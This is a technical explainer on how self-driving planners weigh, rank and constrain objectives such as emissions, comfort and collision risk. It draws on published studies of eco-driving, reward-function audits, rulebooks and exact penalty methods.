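A designer can measure environmental impact in litres of fuel, kilowatt-hours of electricity or grams of carbon dioxide. At each step of a trajectory, the software estimates the amount from the car's speed and acceleration, multiplies it by a weight and adds the result to the total.

On an open road, this mainly affects speed. The energy a car needs to push through the air over each metre grows with the square of its speed v, while the time it spends on that metre is 1/v. With only these two terms, the cost per metre is

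W_E × k × v² + W_T / v

where W_E is the weight on energy, W_T is the weight on time, and k depends on the air and the shape and size of the car. The cost is lowest when v³ = W_T / (2 × k × W_E). Doubling the weight on energy therefore lowers the chosen speed by about a fifth, for example from 108 to 86 km/h. The slower car would have 37 per cent less kinetic energy in a crash. On a motorway where everyone else drives at 108, though, it would hold up traffic and prompt more overtaking.

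In town, much of the saving comes from stopping less. For example, a 1,500-kilogram car might be travelling at 15 metres per second, 150 metres from a red light that will turn green in 15 seconds. If it keeps its speed for as long as possible, it has to stop and loses all 169 kilojoules of its kinetic energy. If it slows to 10 metres per second straight away, it reaches the line as the light changes and still has 75 kilojoules. It then crosses the junction sooner than the car that stopped, and its engine does less work getting back up to speed. An electric car recovers some energy when it brakes, so it gains less from slowing early.

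Gliding also leaves a longer gap in front of the car, which other drivers may move into. The drivers behind have to slow down as well. That can lower their emissions, but it can also keep them from reaching a turning lane or hold up traffic at the previous junction.

### Eco-driving at city intersections

Jayawardana, Freydt and colleagues simulated this kind of driving at about 6,000 intersections with traffic lights in Atlanta, Los Angeles and San Francisco (*Mitigating Metropolitan Carbon Emissions with Dynamic Eco-driving at Scale*, 2024; reported in MIT's *Eco-driving measures could significantly reduce vehicle emissions*, 2025). They identified 33 factors that affect the emissions savings, including road gradient, weather and vehicle age, and built about a million traffic scenarios from them. The US government's standard emissions model takes about three minutes per scenario, so they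 trained neural networks to approximate it.

Their objective for each scenario is to minimise the sum, over all vehicles, of

CO2 emitted + α × travel time

where α sets how much CO2 a second of travel time is worth. The sum includes ordinary human-driven cars as well as those the software controls. The gap to the next vehicle, the speed and the acceleration each have a minimum and a maximum, which are hard constraints.

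The team trained the driving policies with reinforcement learning, which works by trial and error. The training score had terms for speed, being stopped and CO2 but none for collisions, so safety depended on the limits and on the simulator's traffic rules. For each type of intersection, the team trained one policy with a weight of 35 on being stopped and another with a weight of 10. At a sample intersection, most cars under the first policy passed through without stopping. Under the second, when few cars had the software, traffic behaved more as it does with human drivers.

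The team treated traffic flow as a constraint and checked it after training. A policy had to let at least as many vehicles through the intersection as ordinary driving did. It also could not increase the average wait at the previous intersection, and the next intersection had to have room for any extra vehicles. Where neither policy passed, the simulated cars drove normally and the study counted no CO2 saving for that scenario. The finding that eco-driving does not reduce throughput therefore follows from the design. The study measures how much CO2 the cars can save without reducing throughput.

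When every car eco-drove, emissions at the intersections fell by 11 to 22 per cent, depending on the city. When only one car in ten did, the reduction was still a quarter to a half as large, partly because the drivers behind an eco-driving car also drive more smoothly. Emissions fell more in Atlanta than in San Francisco. Jayawardana and colleagues think this may be because Atlanta's higher speed limits and longer approaches give cars more room to adjust their speed.

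Jayawardana and colleagues compared the new driving with simulated human driving on five indirect measures of safety, including how hard cars braked and the time left before a collision if nobody changed course. They judged the new driving to be as safe. These measures cannot show how real people would react to a car that slows down long before a light, and the researchers call for studies of this. Their simulation also assumes that pedestrians and cyclists obey the rules of the road.

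They estimate that the savings could be 1.3 to 2.7 per cent of all US CO2 emissions. That figure assumes that every car eco-drives and that the three cities represent the country. It also relies on 51.9 per cent of American driving being at intersections with traffic lights, a share that includes all miles driven on arterial and collector roads, even rural ones. The national estimate is therefore much less reliable than the results for the three cities.

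### When to cap emissions instead

Jayawardana and colleagues minimise emissions and cap the harm to traffic. A designer could instead minimise travel time and cap CO2, which makes sense when a law or contract sets the limit. For example, if a city centre admits only vehicles that emit nothing, a hybrid car has to switch off its engine there, however much time running it would save.

Elsewhere, a weighted cost usually suits emissions better than a cap, because a gram of CO2 does the same damage whether the car emits it at the start or end of a trip. With a cap, the planner would ignore emissions until the car neared the limit, then put them above its other goals. A planner that looks only a few seconds ahead also cannot tell whether the car will exceed a cap for the whole trip, so another program would have to divide the cap into targets for each stretch of road. If the cap were a hard constraint,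 a car that had reached it could not accelerate out of the way of a lorry, so designers would have to let collision avoidance override the cap.

### Comfort

Planners commonly represent comfort by penalising acceleration and jerk. This often reduces emissions too, but comfort and low emissions can require different driving. *Behavior Planning of Autonomous Cars with Social Perception* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2019) describes a planner built at Berkeley and states that its cost function considers safety, efficiency, comfort and fuel consumption. The function's terms cover distance from the desired path, closeness to other road users, difference from the speed of traffic, acceleration and jerk. Fuel has no term of its own, so the planner can save fuel only by accelerating less. The cost function does not reward driving more slowly than the traffic to reduce air resistance, and the speed term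 penalises it.

The same planner treats safety as both a weighted cost and a hard constraint. It assigns a cost of e^(−d) to being at distance d from another road user, so the cost falls quickly with distance. If d is in metres, the cost before weighting is 0.37 at one metre and 0.007 at five. Separate hard constraints keep the car clear of people, vehicles and the edges of the road. The weighted cost can therefore make the car leave extra room, but a low weight on it cannot permit a collision.

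Acceleration and jerk do not measure everything that passengers feel. Knox and colleagues describe a driver who brakes later than the passenger would like. Even if the car stops in good time, the passenger briefly fears that the driver hasn't noticed the danger. Designers could ask passengers to rate their rides, but the ratings may be biased and the questions may annoy passengers. Knox and colleagues suggest that whether people use the service again might be more informative.

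### How weighted costs go wrong

Engineers often choose a weight because the car then seems to drive well, although the weight is supposed to express how much a value matters. Knox and colleagues asked researchers how they had designed the formulas in their published work on self-driving. All eight teams that answered had written a weighted sum, watched how the car drove, and adjusted the weights or terms until they were satisfied.

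Weights tuned on a few scenes may fail in others. In an example from *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), a simulated self-driving car crashed on a road with only two human-driven cars, although a standard measure of difficulty had rated such scenes as easy. The paper describes a method that searches for the scenes most useful for correcting the weights. In simulated tests, this method produced better weights than choosing scenes at random or choosing the ones that looked hardest.

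Differences in units also make it hard to weigh goals against each other. The formula published with CARLA, a driving simulator that many researchers use, gives one point for each metre of progress. According to Knox and colleagues, the formula measures collision damage from 0 to 1 and gives it a weight of 0.00002. Wrecking the car therefore loses as many points as a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress would earn, although a crash also ends the drive and forfeits the points the car could have earned later. The same weight could be reasonable if damage were a number in the millions. For some values, designers cannot find a common unit. The penalties for breaking traffic law, for example, include fines, hours lost to police and courts, and sometimes prison.

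Even with good weights, adding terms can misrepresent what people want. Knox and colleagues compare a service that always drops passengers off halfway to their destination with one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Both cover half the distance on average, so a term proportional to progress gives them the same score. Knox and colleagues would prefer the second service for their own commutes.

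Very large weights create numerical problems, quite apart from whether they can do the work of a constraint. Gerdes and Thornton warn that when some costs are orders of magnitude greater than others, the planner may produce extreme or rapidly changing commands. A simple cost shows why solvers struggle:

J = 1,000,000 × x² + y²

A basic solver moves downhill in steps proportional to the slope. The slope in x is extremely steep, so the solver needs a tiny step size to avoid overshooting. Each step then reduces y by at most two parts in a million, so halving y takes about 350,000 steps. Better solvers rescale the problem, but a large spread of weights can still make them less accurate. Large weights also amplify noise. If a pedestrian's estimated position shifts by a few centimetres between plans, a heavily weighted term can make the steering jerk.

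A long formula makes it even harder for reviewers to tell which values come first. For example, a formula that penalises both collisions and repair bills counts damage to the car twice. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) warns that too many terms make tuning harder and obscure the main objective. Publications also often leave out details reviewers need. Of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues examined most closely, only one fully described its formula, the length of a time step, the conditions that end a drive, and the weight given to later outcomes.

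### The motorcyclist with the helmet

A cost function can also be clear and numerically sound but still produce perverse choices, as in Goodall's example of the planner that steers towards the motorcyclist with the helmet. That choice reduces the expected harm in a single crash, but if every car made it, helmets would protect riders less, and some riders might stop wearing them. The cost function measures the harm that a trajectory would do, but not how people would respond to cars that always chose this way. Gerdes and Thornton extend the example to cars. A planner might aim for the vehicle that protects its occupants best, which would take away the benefit from people who had deliberately bought a safer car.

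Changing whose injuries count does not remove the difficulty. Gerdes and Thornton note that a car designed mainly to protect its occupants might place little weight on pedestrians, since hitting a pedestrian usually injures the occupants less than hitting another vehicle. A car that minimises total harm might injure its own occupants more severely to spare others, which buyers are unlikely to welcome. Designers can add fairness terms that penalise an uneven spread of risk, but these need weights too. Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, concluded that there was no obvious way to encode complex human morals effectively in software.

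### The collision rates that published formulas accept

Knox and colleagues developed a way to calculate how many collisions a reward function will tolerate. A reward function is a cost function with the sign reversed, so a higher score is better. They reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten closely, often writing to the researchers for missing details. From this work they drew up eight checks that engineers can apply to a reward or cost function.

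One check compares a car that stays safely parked with a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Almost everyone would prefer the first outcome. Nine of the ten reward functions allowed the comparison, and seven of those scored the crash higher. One of the seven gives points for speed ten times a second and deducts only 10 for a collision. On a 125-metre route, the drive that ends in a crash scores about 600 and the parked car scores −50.

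For the other two functions, Knox and colleagues asked how likely a crash would have to be for staying parked to be the better choice. One function, from research on crossing intersections, adds 1 for getting across, deducts 10 for a collision, and deducts 0.01 for every 0.2 seconds that pass.

- A successful crossing that takes four seconds scores 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.
- A crossing that ends in a collision halfway scores −0.1 − 10 = −10.1.
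- A car that never moves scores −1 when its 20 seconds run out.

If p is the probability of success, driving and staying put are equally good when

0.8 × p − 10.1 × (1 − p) = −1

The solution is p = 0.835, so this function favours driving as long as fewer than about one in six attempts ends in a crash. The crossing is about 20 metres long, so that limit equals one collision every 110 metres.

Under the most cautious of the nine functions, a collision every 1.02 kilometres is acceptable. A car that collided that often would crash about 2,000 times as often as drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17, based on a rough estimate of those drivers' crash rate by Knox and colleagues.

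These figures depend on assumptions such as the time limit. The intersection study used a limit of 60 seconds instead of 20 when something blocked the car's view. If nothing else changed, a car that never moved would then score −3, and a collision about every 47 metres would be acceptable under the function. The time limit therefore helps determine how much risk is worth taking. One of the nine functions was for a racing game, where real-world safety standards do not apply. All nine come from research papers published between 2017 and 2020, so they do not show what companies use on public roads.

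One reason to keep collision penalties low is that a planner crashes often early in training, and with a realistic penalty it may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a low penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

They also found that at least 13 of the 19 papers rewarded a style of driving rather than its results, for instance by penalising lane changes. Such a penalty may encourage steady driving most of the time, but it also makes the car less likely to move away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Giving too much weight to a stand-in for good results, such as lane keeping, can therefore make the drive worse overall, whereas trading fuel against time can improve it because people care about both for their own sake.

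Later work has taken up several of these criticisms. Three of the audit's authors, including Knox, contributed to a 2023 paper on the perils of trial-and-error reward design. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) cites both papers and covers tuning and learning reward functions. *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) proposes combining the rewards for safety, progress and comfort in a formal model, so that engineers can check the design before training begins. The model's rewards can vary with conditions such as the weather.

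*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still found weaknesses in how researchers combined objectives, and it found reward formulas that ignored the driving context. It calls for a framework to validate reward formulas. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) reports that most earlier studies used expert knowledge to set the weights. Engineers can instead infer the weights from recorded human driving, as Sun and colleagues do, but the 2025 paper notes that this requires a lot of good data and produces results that are hard to explain.

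## Can values be ranked instead of weighed?

In a strict ranking, a lower rule affects the choice only between trajectories that tie on every rule above it, so engineers do not have to assign weights to the values. They have to decide whether clearance matters more than lane keeping, but not how many centimetres of clearance justify crossing a line. A ranking also avoids the infeasibility that hard constraints can cause, because the planner selects the trajectory that breaks the rules least instead of requiring one that breaks none.

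Much of the later work on ranking builds on the rulebook, which *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* introduced in 2019. Andrea Censi and colleagues developed it at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company, to specify how its cars should behave.

### Rules and outcomes

A rule in a rulebook is a function r that gives each outcome x a number r(x). The number is zero if the outcome complies with the rule, and it grows as the violation gets worse. An outcome includes the movements of everyone in the scene, not only the car's.

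Censi and colleagues assume that the car will sometimes have to break a rule, so how the rule measures violations matters. If a speed-limit rule gave 0 for compliance and 1 for any speeding, a car that had to speed would have no reason to speed less. They suggest measuring the time spent above the limit, or multiplying that time by the largest excess. For collisions with people, they suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that cannot avoid a collision slows down as much as possible.

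A rulebook is a finite set of rules with priorities among them. One rule may rank above another, or the two may have equal rank. The designers may also leave two rules incomparable, which means that neither takes priority and they do not count as equals either. These priorities produce an order on outcomes. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if

for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a higher-ranking rule r′ with r′(x) < r′(y).

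In other words, x may do worse than y on a rule only if it does better on a more important one. If the rules are ranked in a single line from most to least important, this is the lexicographic order.

A rulebook's definition does not forbid any outcome, so no outcome is infeasible. If every available outcome is catastrophic, the car must still choose the least catastrophic one. For the same reason, a regulator cannot rely on a rulebook to guarantee that the car will never hit a pedestrian. If the top rule is to avoid hitting pedestrians, the rulebook guarantees only that the planner will choose such a collision only if every alternative it has found violates that rule at least as badly.

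### Four ways to deal with an obstacle

Censi and colleagues illustrate the order with an obstacle in the car's lane, four trajectories and four rules. For simplicity, each of the first three rules gives 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise.

| Trajectory | Blockage | Lane keeping | Obstacle clearance | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop behind the obstacle | 1 | 0 | 1 | shortest |
| Squeeze past inside the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 | second shortest |
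| Cross the line | 0 | 1 | 0 | second longest |
| Cross the line on a longer path | 0 | 1 | 0 | longest |

Suppose that blockage ranks at the top and path length at the bottom, with lane keeping and clearance incomparable in between. Stopping is then the worst choice, although it has the shortest path, because it is the only trajectory that violates the top rule. The two trajectories that cross the line tie on everything except length, so the shorter one is better. Squeezing past and crossing the line each do better on one of the incomparable rules, so the rulebook ranks neither above the other and the manufacturer may choose either.

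Adding a priority between those two rules settles the matter:

- If lane keeping ranks above clearance, squeezing past is best, followed by crossing the line, crossing it on a longer path, and stopping.
- If clearance ranks above lane keeping, crossing the line is best, followed by crossing it on a longer path, squeezing past, and stopping.

A weighted sum can produce a compromise here, such as the close pass in the Stanford test. With a strict ranking, the planner satisfies the higher rule as fully as it can before it considers the lower one, so it does not compromise between them.

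### Refining a rulebook

Traffic rules in different countries have much in common, so Censi and colleagues propose starting from a shared rulebook and adapting it. They define three operations that make a rulebook more specific without reversing any preference it already contains.

- **Priority refinement** adds a priority between two rules, as with lane keeping and clearance above.
- **Rule aggregation** merges rules of equal rank into one, for instance by adding up their violations with positive weights.
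- **Rule augmentation** adds a new rule below all the others.

A new rule has to go at the bottom because it could otherwise overturn existing preferences. If a city added a ban on entering bus lanes and ranked it above keeping clearance from obstacles, a car that used to move into the bus lane to pass an obstacle might stay in its own lane and pass closer to it. An authority that wants a new rule near the top therefore has to reconsider the shared rulebook rather than just extend it.

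A ranking can still need weights when two rules share the same rank. In one experiment, the car had to reach the left lane before turning left at an intersection, but a stationary vehicle kept it from changing lanes early enough. One rule penalised changing lanes close to the intersection, and another penalised turning away from the direction of the lane. The two had equal rank, so the team combined them in a weighted sum, and the car's path depended on the weight.

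nuTonomy's production software used about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that full coverage of the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore, down to "do not scare farm animals", would take about 200 rules in roughly a dozen ranked groups. That is about 17 rules per group, so designers would still have to weigh many rules against others in the same group.

### Collisions at fault

A rulebook can also rank some collisions above others. Censi and colleagues tested this on the planner of a Renault Zoe research car, set up for driving on the left. They simulated two vehicles suddenly appearing about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, both moving slowly towards the car. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it needed 12.9 metres to stop and could not avoid a collision.

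When a vehicle came toward the car in the wrong lane, the planner at first had a single rule for all collisions, which measured the car's speed at impact. It swerved into the opposite lane because the longer path gave the car more room to brake, even though the car would hit a vehicle that was driving correctly. The team then split the rule in two and gave higher priority to avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault than to avoiding those that someone else had caused. With this ranking, the planner stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was driving the wrong way.

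The second ranking protects people who have obeyed the rules, and it matches the aim of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety that the car should never cause a collision. But it makes the car accept a faster impact to avoid being at fault. Because the ranking is strict, the car would do this even if the impact were far more severe. For example, it would choose a head-on crash if it could avoid one only by scraping a parked car.

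### How a planner follows a ranking

The usual method works from the top down. The planner finds the smallest possible violation of the highest rule and adds that value as a constraint. It then minimises the violation of the next rule among the remaining trajectories, and so on. For example, it might find that full clearance is possible, then find which trajectories with full clearance cross the line least, then choose the shortest of those. Each rule requires another optimisation, with more constraints than the one before.

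Xiao and colleagues' planner first treats every rule as a hard constraint, enforced with control barrier functions. On an uneventful road, this first attempt succeeds. If no trajectory satisfies every rule, the planner relaxes the lowest-ranked group of rules. If that fails, it relaxes only the second-lowest group, then the lowest two together, then only the third-lowest, and continues until it finds a solution. It never relaxes the car's physical limits.

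With three groups, the planner tries at most eight combinations, but each extra group doubles that maximum, so a dozen groups could require 4,096. The method also uses weights. Once the planner has relaxed several rules, it penalises their violations in a weighted sum, with larger weights for higher-ranking rules. The ranking determines which rules the car may break, and the weights affect how far it breaks each one.

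### A planner with twelve ranked rules

*Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) replaces the sequence of optimisations with a single one. Signal temporal logic is a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time, such as "always stay in the lane" or "eventually pass the obstacle". It also gives a number for how far a trajectory meets or violates each requirement. The planner assigns each violation a level and combines the levels into one whole number, with higher-ranked rules in the leading digits. It then samples many trajectories and looks for the one with the lowest number.

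The team ranked twelve rules. The car's physical limits and collision avoidance come first, followed by making way for ambulances. Rules on distance, lanes, right of way and speed come next, and comfort and punctuality come last. In one simulation, the car was about to turn left at a busy intersection when an ambulance approached from behind. The car moved aside for the ambulance, returned to its lane and started to cross. When an impatient driver cut in, the car braked hard and then followed that driver.

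The team also compared the planner with the top-down method on 1,750 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of traffic scenes for testing planners.

| | Single optimisation | Top-down sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Average computing time | 0.38 s | 4.9 s |
| Scenarios without a feasible solution | none reported | 51.3% |

When both methods found a trajectory, the results were almost equally good. The top-down version's high failure rate is partly due to its implementation, which discarded every sampled trajectory that did not match the results for the higher rules. In about half of the scenarios, this left no trajectories. A solver that turns each result into a constraint can create an infeasible problem even though a rulebook has no infeasible outcomes.

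The new planner is still too slow to replan at every 0.2-second step. It also isn't guaranteed to find the best trajectory. On the same problems, its solver did at least as well as each of five others in 74 to 93 per cent of scenarios, but sometimes another solver found a better trajectory. The planner predicts that other road users will keep their current speed and direction. The team hasn't yet tested it on a real car.

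The tests also show that a sensible ranking can produce bad driving if a rule measures violations poorly. When the team measured violations only by duration, the car drove off the road to make way for the ambulance and did not return. A measure based only on the greatest distance outside the lane gives the same number whether or not the car later returns. Halder and colleagues therefore combine distance and duration, which requires a weight inside the rule.

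The proposed planner is meant for situations where an ordinary planner cannot satisfy every rule. Because it then breaks rules deliberately, the proposal requires a human operator or an automated checking system to approve the manoeuvre first. Without approval, the car would carry out a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision.

### The problem of trivial gains

A strict ranking lets a tiny improvement on a high rule outweigh any loss on the rules below it. In a two-rule example from Halder and colleagues, a trajectory with violations of 3.005 on the higher rule and 100 on the lower one beats a trajectory with violations of 3.006 and 2. Few people would accept 98 more units of one violation to reduce another by 0.001.

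Xiao and colleagues ran into the same problem when they used a ranking to judge recorded driving. Their test fails a trajectory if the software can find one that is even slightly better. They expected this to fail too many trajectories in practice, and suggested a "provisional pass" for borderline cases.

Uncertainty makes the problem worse. A planner that puts every reduction in collision risk first would keep slowing down until the car stopped. Two trajectories will almost never have exactly the same estimated risk, so the lower rules will almost never affect the choice. Small errors in the estimates can also reverse the choice from one planning cycle to the next.

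The objection is weaker for rules that many trajectories satisfy completely. In the overtaking experiment at nuTonomy, for example, the clearance rule measured only how far the car fell short of a set distance. Every trajectory that left at least that distance scored zero, so the planner could choose among them based on lane keeping. Most replies to the objection involve creating such ties.

### Levels, equal ranks and incomparable rules

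Halder and colleagues deliberately group violations into levels so that similar ones tie. Exceeding a speed limit by 0.5 km/h or 1 km/h can fall in the same level, while exceeding it by 10 km/h falls in a much worse one. In one simplified test, the planner accepted a slightly larger violation of the second rule, which let it satisfy the third. An exact ranking would have prevented this. The team treats such departures from the exact ranking as errors and shows that finer levels reduce them. But the objection is that an exact ranking prevents such trades, so designers may prefer coarser levels.

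It might seem simpler to call two trajectories tied whenever their violations are close enough, but this can lead to circular preferences. Suppose that any difference of less than 1 on the top rule counts as a tie:

| Trajectory | Top rule | Lower rule |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0 | 3 |
| B | 0.8 | 2 |
| C | 1.6 | 1 |

B beats A and C beats B, because each pair ties on the top rule. But A beats C, because they differ by 1.6 on that rule, so the planner has no best choice. Fixed levels prevent this cycle, because a trajectory's level doesn't depend on what it is compared with. However, they can separate violations that are almost equal. If a level ends at 7, a violation of 7.01 counts as worse than one of 6.99, and no gain on a lower rule can make up for it.

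Giving rules equal rank also allows trade-offs between them, but designers must first choose how to combine the violations. They can use a weighted sum, or count only the larger violation, as Xiao and colleagues do when they compare trajectories. Either way, they have to put the violations on a common scale, which ranking was supposed to make unnecessary. If collision risk and delay had equal rank, a large enough time saving could again justify a greater risk of a collision.

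Incomparable rules suit cases where a regulator does not want to rank two values, such as protecting property and protecting animals. They don't help when safety ranks above everything else, because safety is then comparable with every other rule. The car must still choose a trajectory, so whoever builds the planner has to make the decision the regulator left open.

### Setting an acceptable risk

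Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, answers the objection by giving each rule a threshold of acceptable risk. Wongpiromsarn also worked on the original rulebooks, which compare complete outcomes. A planner has to choose before it knows what other people will do, so the new version compares the car's trajectories instead. For each trajectory τ and rule r, it calculates

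r_risk(τ) = max(ρ(τ) − γ, 0)

Here ρ(τ) is the risk of violating the rule and γ is the highest acceptable risk. Trajectories with a risk at or below γ all score zero, so lower-ranked rules can decide between them. Risk can be any number that summarises the possible violations, and designers can choose a different measure for each rule. It could be the average violation, the worst possible one, the average over the worst few per cent of cases, or the level that the violation stays within with a given probability, such as 99.9 per cent.

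Wongpiromsarn proves that the resulting order contains no circular preferences. If another trajectory has a lower excess risk than the chosen one on one rule, the chosen trajectory must have a lower excess risk on another rule that does not rank below the first. An engineer can therefore explain a choice by naming the rule that justified it.

In a worked example, a car travels at 15 metres per second, and a group of pedestrians walks on the pavement 25 metres ahead. One of them might step into the road, and some are more likely to if the car slows down, because they think it is letting them cross. The collision rule measures the square of the speed at impact.

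| Trajectory | Chance that a pedestrian steps out | Speed at impact | Average violation of the collision rule | Lower rules violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 1 in 1,000 | 15 m/s | 0.225 | none |
| Brake gently | 1 in 100 | 13.2 m/s | 1.75 | traffic flow |
| Brake to a stop | 1 in 50 | no impact | 0 | traffic flow, comfort |
| Keep speed and move over by 1 m | 1 in 1,000 | no impact | 0 | lane keeping |

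Braking gently looks cautious, but its average violation is almost eight times that of keeping the same speed, because it makes a pedestrian ten times as likely to step out. Lane keeping ranks below collisions and above traffic flow and comfort, which are incomparable. The best trajectory depends on the risk that the designers accept:

- If a 1-in-1,000 chance of a collision is acceptable, the car keeps its speed.
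- If only a smaller chance is acceptable, the car brakes to a stop, or moves over if the designers also accept leaving the lane by a metre.
- If the designers look only at the worst case and set a threshold between 175 and 225, the car brakes gently, provided that leaving the lane by a metre is not acceptable.

The last threshold looks technical, but it treats hitting a pedestrian at 13.2 metres per second (48 km/h) as acceptable and hitting one at 15 (54 km/h) as unacceptable. With a 1-in-1,000 chance of a collision, a car that passed a thousand such groups without slowing down would hit one pedestrian on average. The example also leaves out oncoming traffic, which can make moving over dangerous. Wongpiromsarn based it on an incident in Romania in which a Tesla hit an oncoming car after swerving around a person who had fallen into the road.

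### Planning with thresholds

The March paper defines the order but does not provide a fast way to find the best trajectory for every measure of risk. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026), published in September, gives an algorithm for this. The algorithm goes through the rules from the top. If some candidate plans meet a rule's threshold, it keeps those and moves on to the next rule. If none do, it looks for the plans that exceed the threshold by the least.

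To search efficiently, the algorithm divides the possible plans into regions and calculates the lowest risk that any plan in a region could have. It discards regions that cannot contain the best plan and splits the others. When time runs out, it returns the best plan it has found and, for each rule, a limit on how far that plan's excess risk can be from the lowest available at that stage of the search. The limit is valid only if the designers know how quickly the risks can change from one plan to another.

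Wongpiromsarn tested the algorithm on a simulated highway merge between two vehicles whose drivers might react promptly, late, weakly or not at all. The rules, in order of priority, covered collisions, how hard the vehicle behind had to brake, a three-second gap to the vehicles in front and behind, and comfort. For the first three, the algorithm measured risk as the average over the worst cases.

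The starting plan did not account for the other vehicles, but its collision risk was already acceptable, so the algorithm moved on to the next rule almost immediately. The braking required of the vehicle behind was 0.28 m/s² above its threshold. The algorithm took less than a millisecond to find a plan that met this threshold, and reached its final plan within 22 milliseconds. Under a strict ranking without thresholds, the algorithm would have kept trying to reduce the collision risk first.

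The whole search took 50.3 milliseconds on average, fast enough to plan about 20 times a second. However, that figure excludes the time spent evaluating the risks, which the algorithm did about 370 times per search by simulating how other drivers would react. Wongpiromsarn notes that a neural network usually replaces these simulations in practice, and its errors would affect the results. The test also sampled pairs of plans to estimate how quickly the risks could change, so the limits it calculated are only as reliable as those estimates.

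Thresholds solve the problem of trivial gains only when some plan meets them. On an icy road where every plan exceeds the acceptable collision risk, the smallest reduction in that risk again takes priority over every lower-ranked goal. But when several plans meet the threshold, a plan just within the limit ties with one a hundred times safer, and a slightly smoother ride can decide between them. Designers could address this by including collision risk twice, at the top with a threshold and lower down without one. To let the planner trade the remaining risk against time or comfort, they would have to rank it equally with those goals and choose weights.

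## Can a large enough weight do the work of a constraint?

Optimising ranked values in order takes a separate optimisation for each level, and a planner that replans ten times a second has little time for them. Hard constraints can leave the planner with no trajectory that satisfies them all. A single weighted sum avoids both problems, so engineers often imitate a constraint by putting a very large weight on violations of it. Whether this works depends on the shape of the penalty as well as its size.

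### Two penalties for one limit

Let x be the car's sideways position in metres. The cost (x − 2)² is lowest at x = 2, but a limit requires x to be 1 or less. If this limit is a hard constraint, the planner chooses x = 1, the permitted position closest to 2.

A linear penalty adds w for each metre beyond the limit:

cost = (x − 2)² + w × max(0, x − 1)

Beyond the limit, the slope of this cost is 2(x − 2) + w. Setting it to zero gives x = 2 − w/2, so a weight of 1 puts the car at 1.5 and a weight of 2 puts it at 1. With any larger weight, the cost rises as soon as the car crosses the limit, so the planner still chooses 1.

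A squared penalty adds w × (x − 1)² beyond the limit instead. The slope is then 2(x − 2) + 2w(x − 1), which is zero at

x = 1 + 1/(1 + w)

| Weight w | Position with linear penalty | Position with squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.333 |
| 9 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 99 | 1 | 1.01 |
| 999 | 1 | 1.001 |

With the squared penalty, the car breaks the limit no matter how large the weight is, because the first millimetre beyond the limit adds almost nothing to the penalty while the original cost is still falling at a rate of 2 per metre. Reducing the violation to a tenth requires a weight about ten times larger.

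Engineers call a penalty exact if some finite weight makes the planner obey the limit whenever that is possible. *Soft Constraints and Exact Penalty Functions in Model Predictive Control* (Kerrigan and Maciejowski, 2000) applies the idea to MPC. In the example, the threshold is 2 because the original cost falls at that rate where the car reaches the limit. The Stanford planner's slack penalty, W × σ, is also linear, so its weight of 30,000 keeps the car inside the free space if a trajectory inside exists and if going a metre further out never reduces the other terms in the formula by more than 30,000.

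The threshold depends on the situation. If the lowest-cost position moves from 2 to 5, the original cost falls at a rate of 8 at the limit. A weight of 2 then puts the car at x = 4, three metres past the limit. Designers can set the weight well above the threshold, but *An Exterior/Interior-point Approach to Infeasibility in Model Predictive Control* warns that a linear term that is too small may lose exactness and that a large one may be detrimental.

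### Several ranked levels

With several levels, the weights also have to settle conflicts between rules. Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC*, work out when a weighted sum selects the same trajectory as a strict ranking. They work at Torc Robotics, a subsidiary of the lorry maker Daimler Truck, and published the paper in August. Their planner minimises

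J + w₁ × V₁ + w₂ × V₂ + …

where V₁ is the total violation of the top-ranked rules, V₂ that of the next level, and so on. J covers performance, such as keeping to the desired speed. The weights reproduce the ranking if no trajectory has a lower total than the one that the ranking would select.

The theory assumes the problem is convex, meaning that any blend of two possible trajectories is also possible, and that J and the measures of violation are bowl-shaped. If the penalties are linear and the rules are linear in the trajectory, a quick calculation can check whether given weights are valid. A second calculation finds weights well inside the valid range.

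In one of the paper's examples, a planner chooses two numbers, a and b, each between 0 and 10. Performance improves by 2 for each unit of a and by 1 for each unit of b. The top rule requires a + b to be at most 8, and the second requires a to be at most 3. A strict ranking selects a = 3 and b = 5, and so does a weighted sum if both rules' weights are above 1, such as 1.5 and 1.5. Weights of 100 and 0.5 fail even though the first is 200 times the second, because the planner obeys the top rule but sets a to 8 and b to 0, which breaks the second rule by 5.

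Engineers commonly make each rule's weight far larger than the weight of the rule ranked below it. Hajieghrary and colleagues argue that this is the wrong test because it compares the weights only with each other. Each weight also has to exceed what the car would gain by breaking the rule. When two rules conflict directly, the higher-ranked one needs a larger weight, but the difference can be small. Suppose the sideways-position example also had a lower-ranked rule requiring x to be at least 3, with a linear penalty and a weight of 100. The limit at x = 1 would hold with a weight of 102, which equals the 100 from the lower rule plus the 2 from the original cost.

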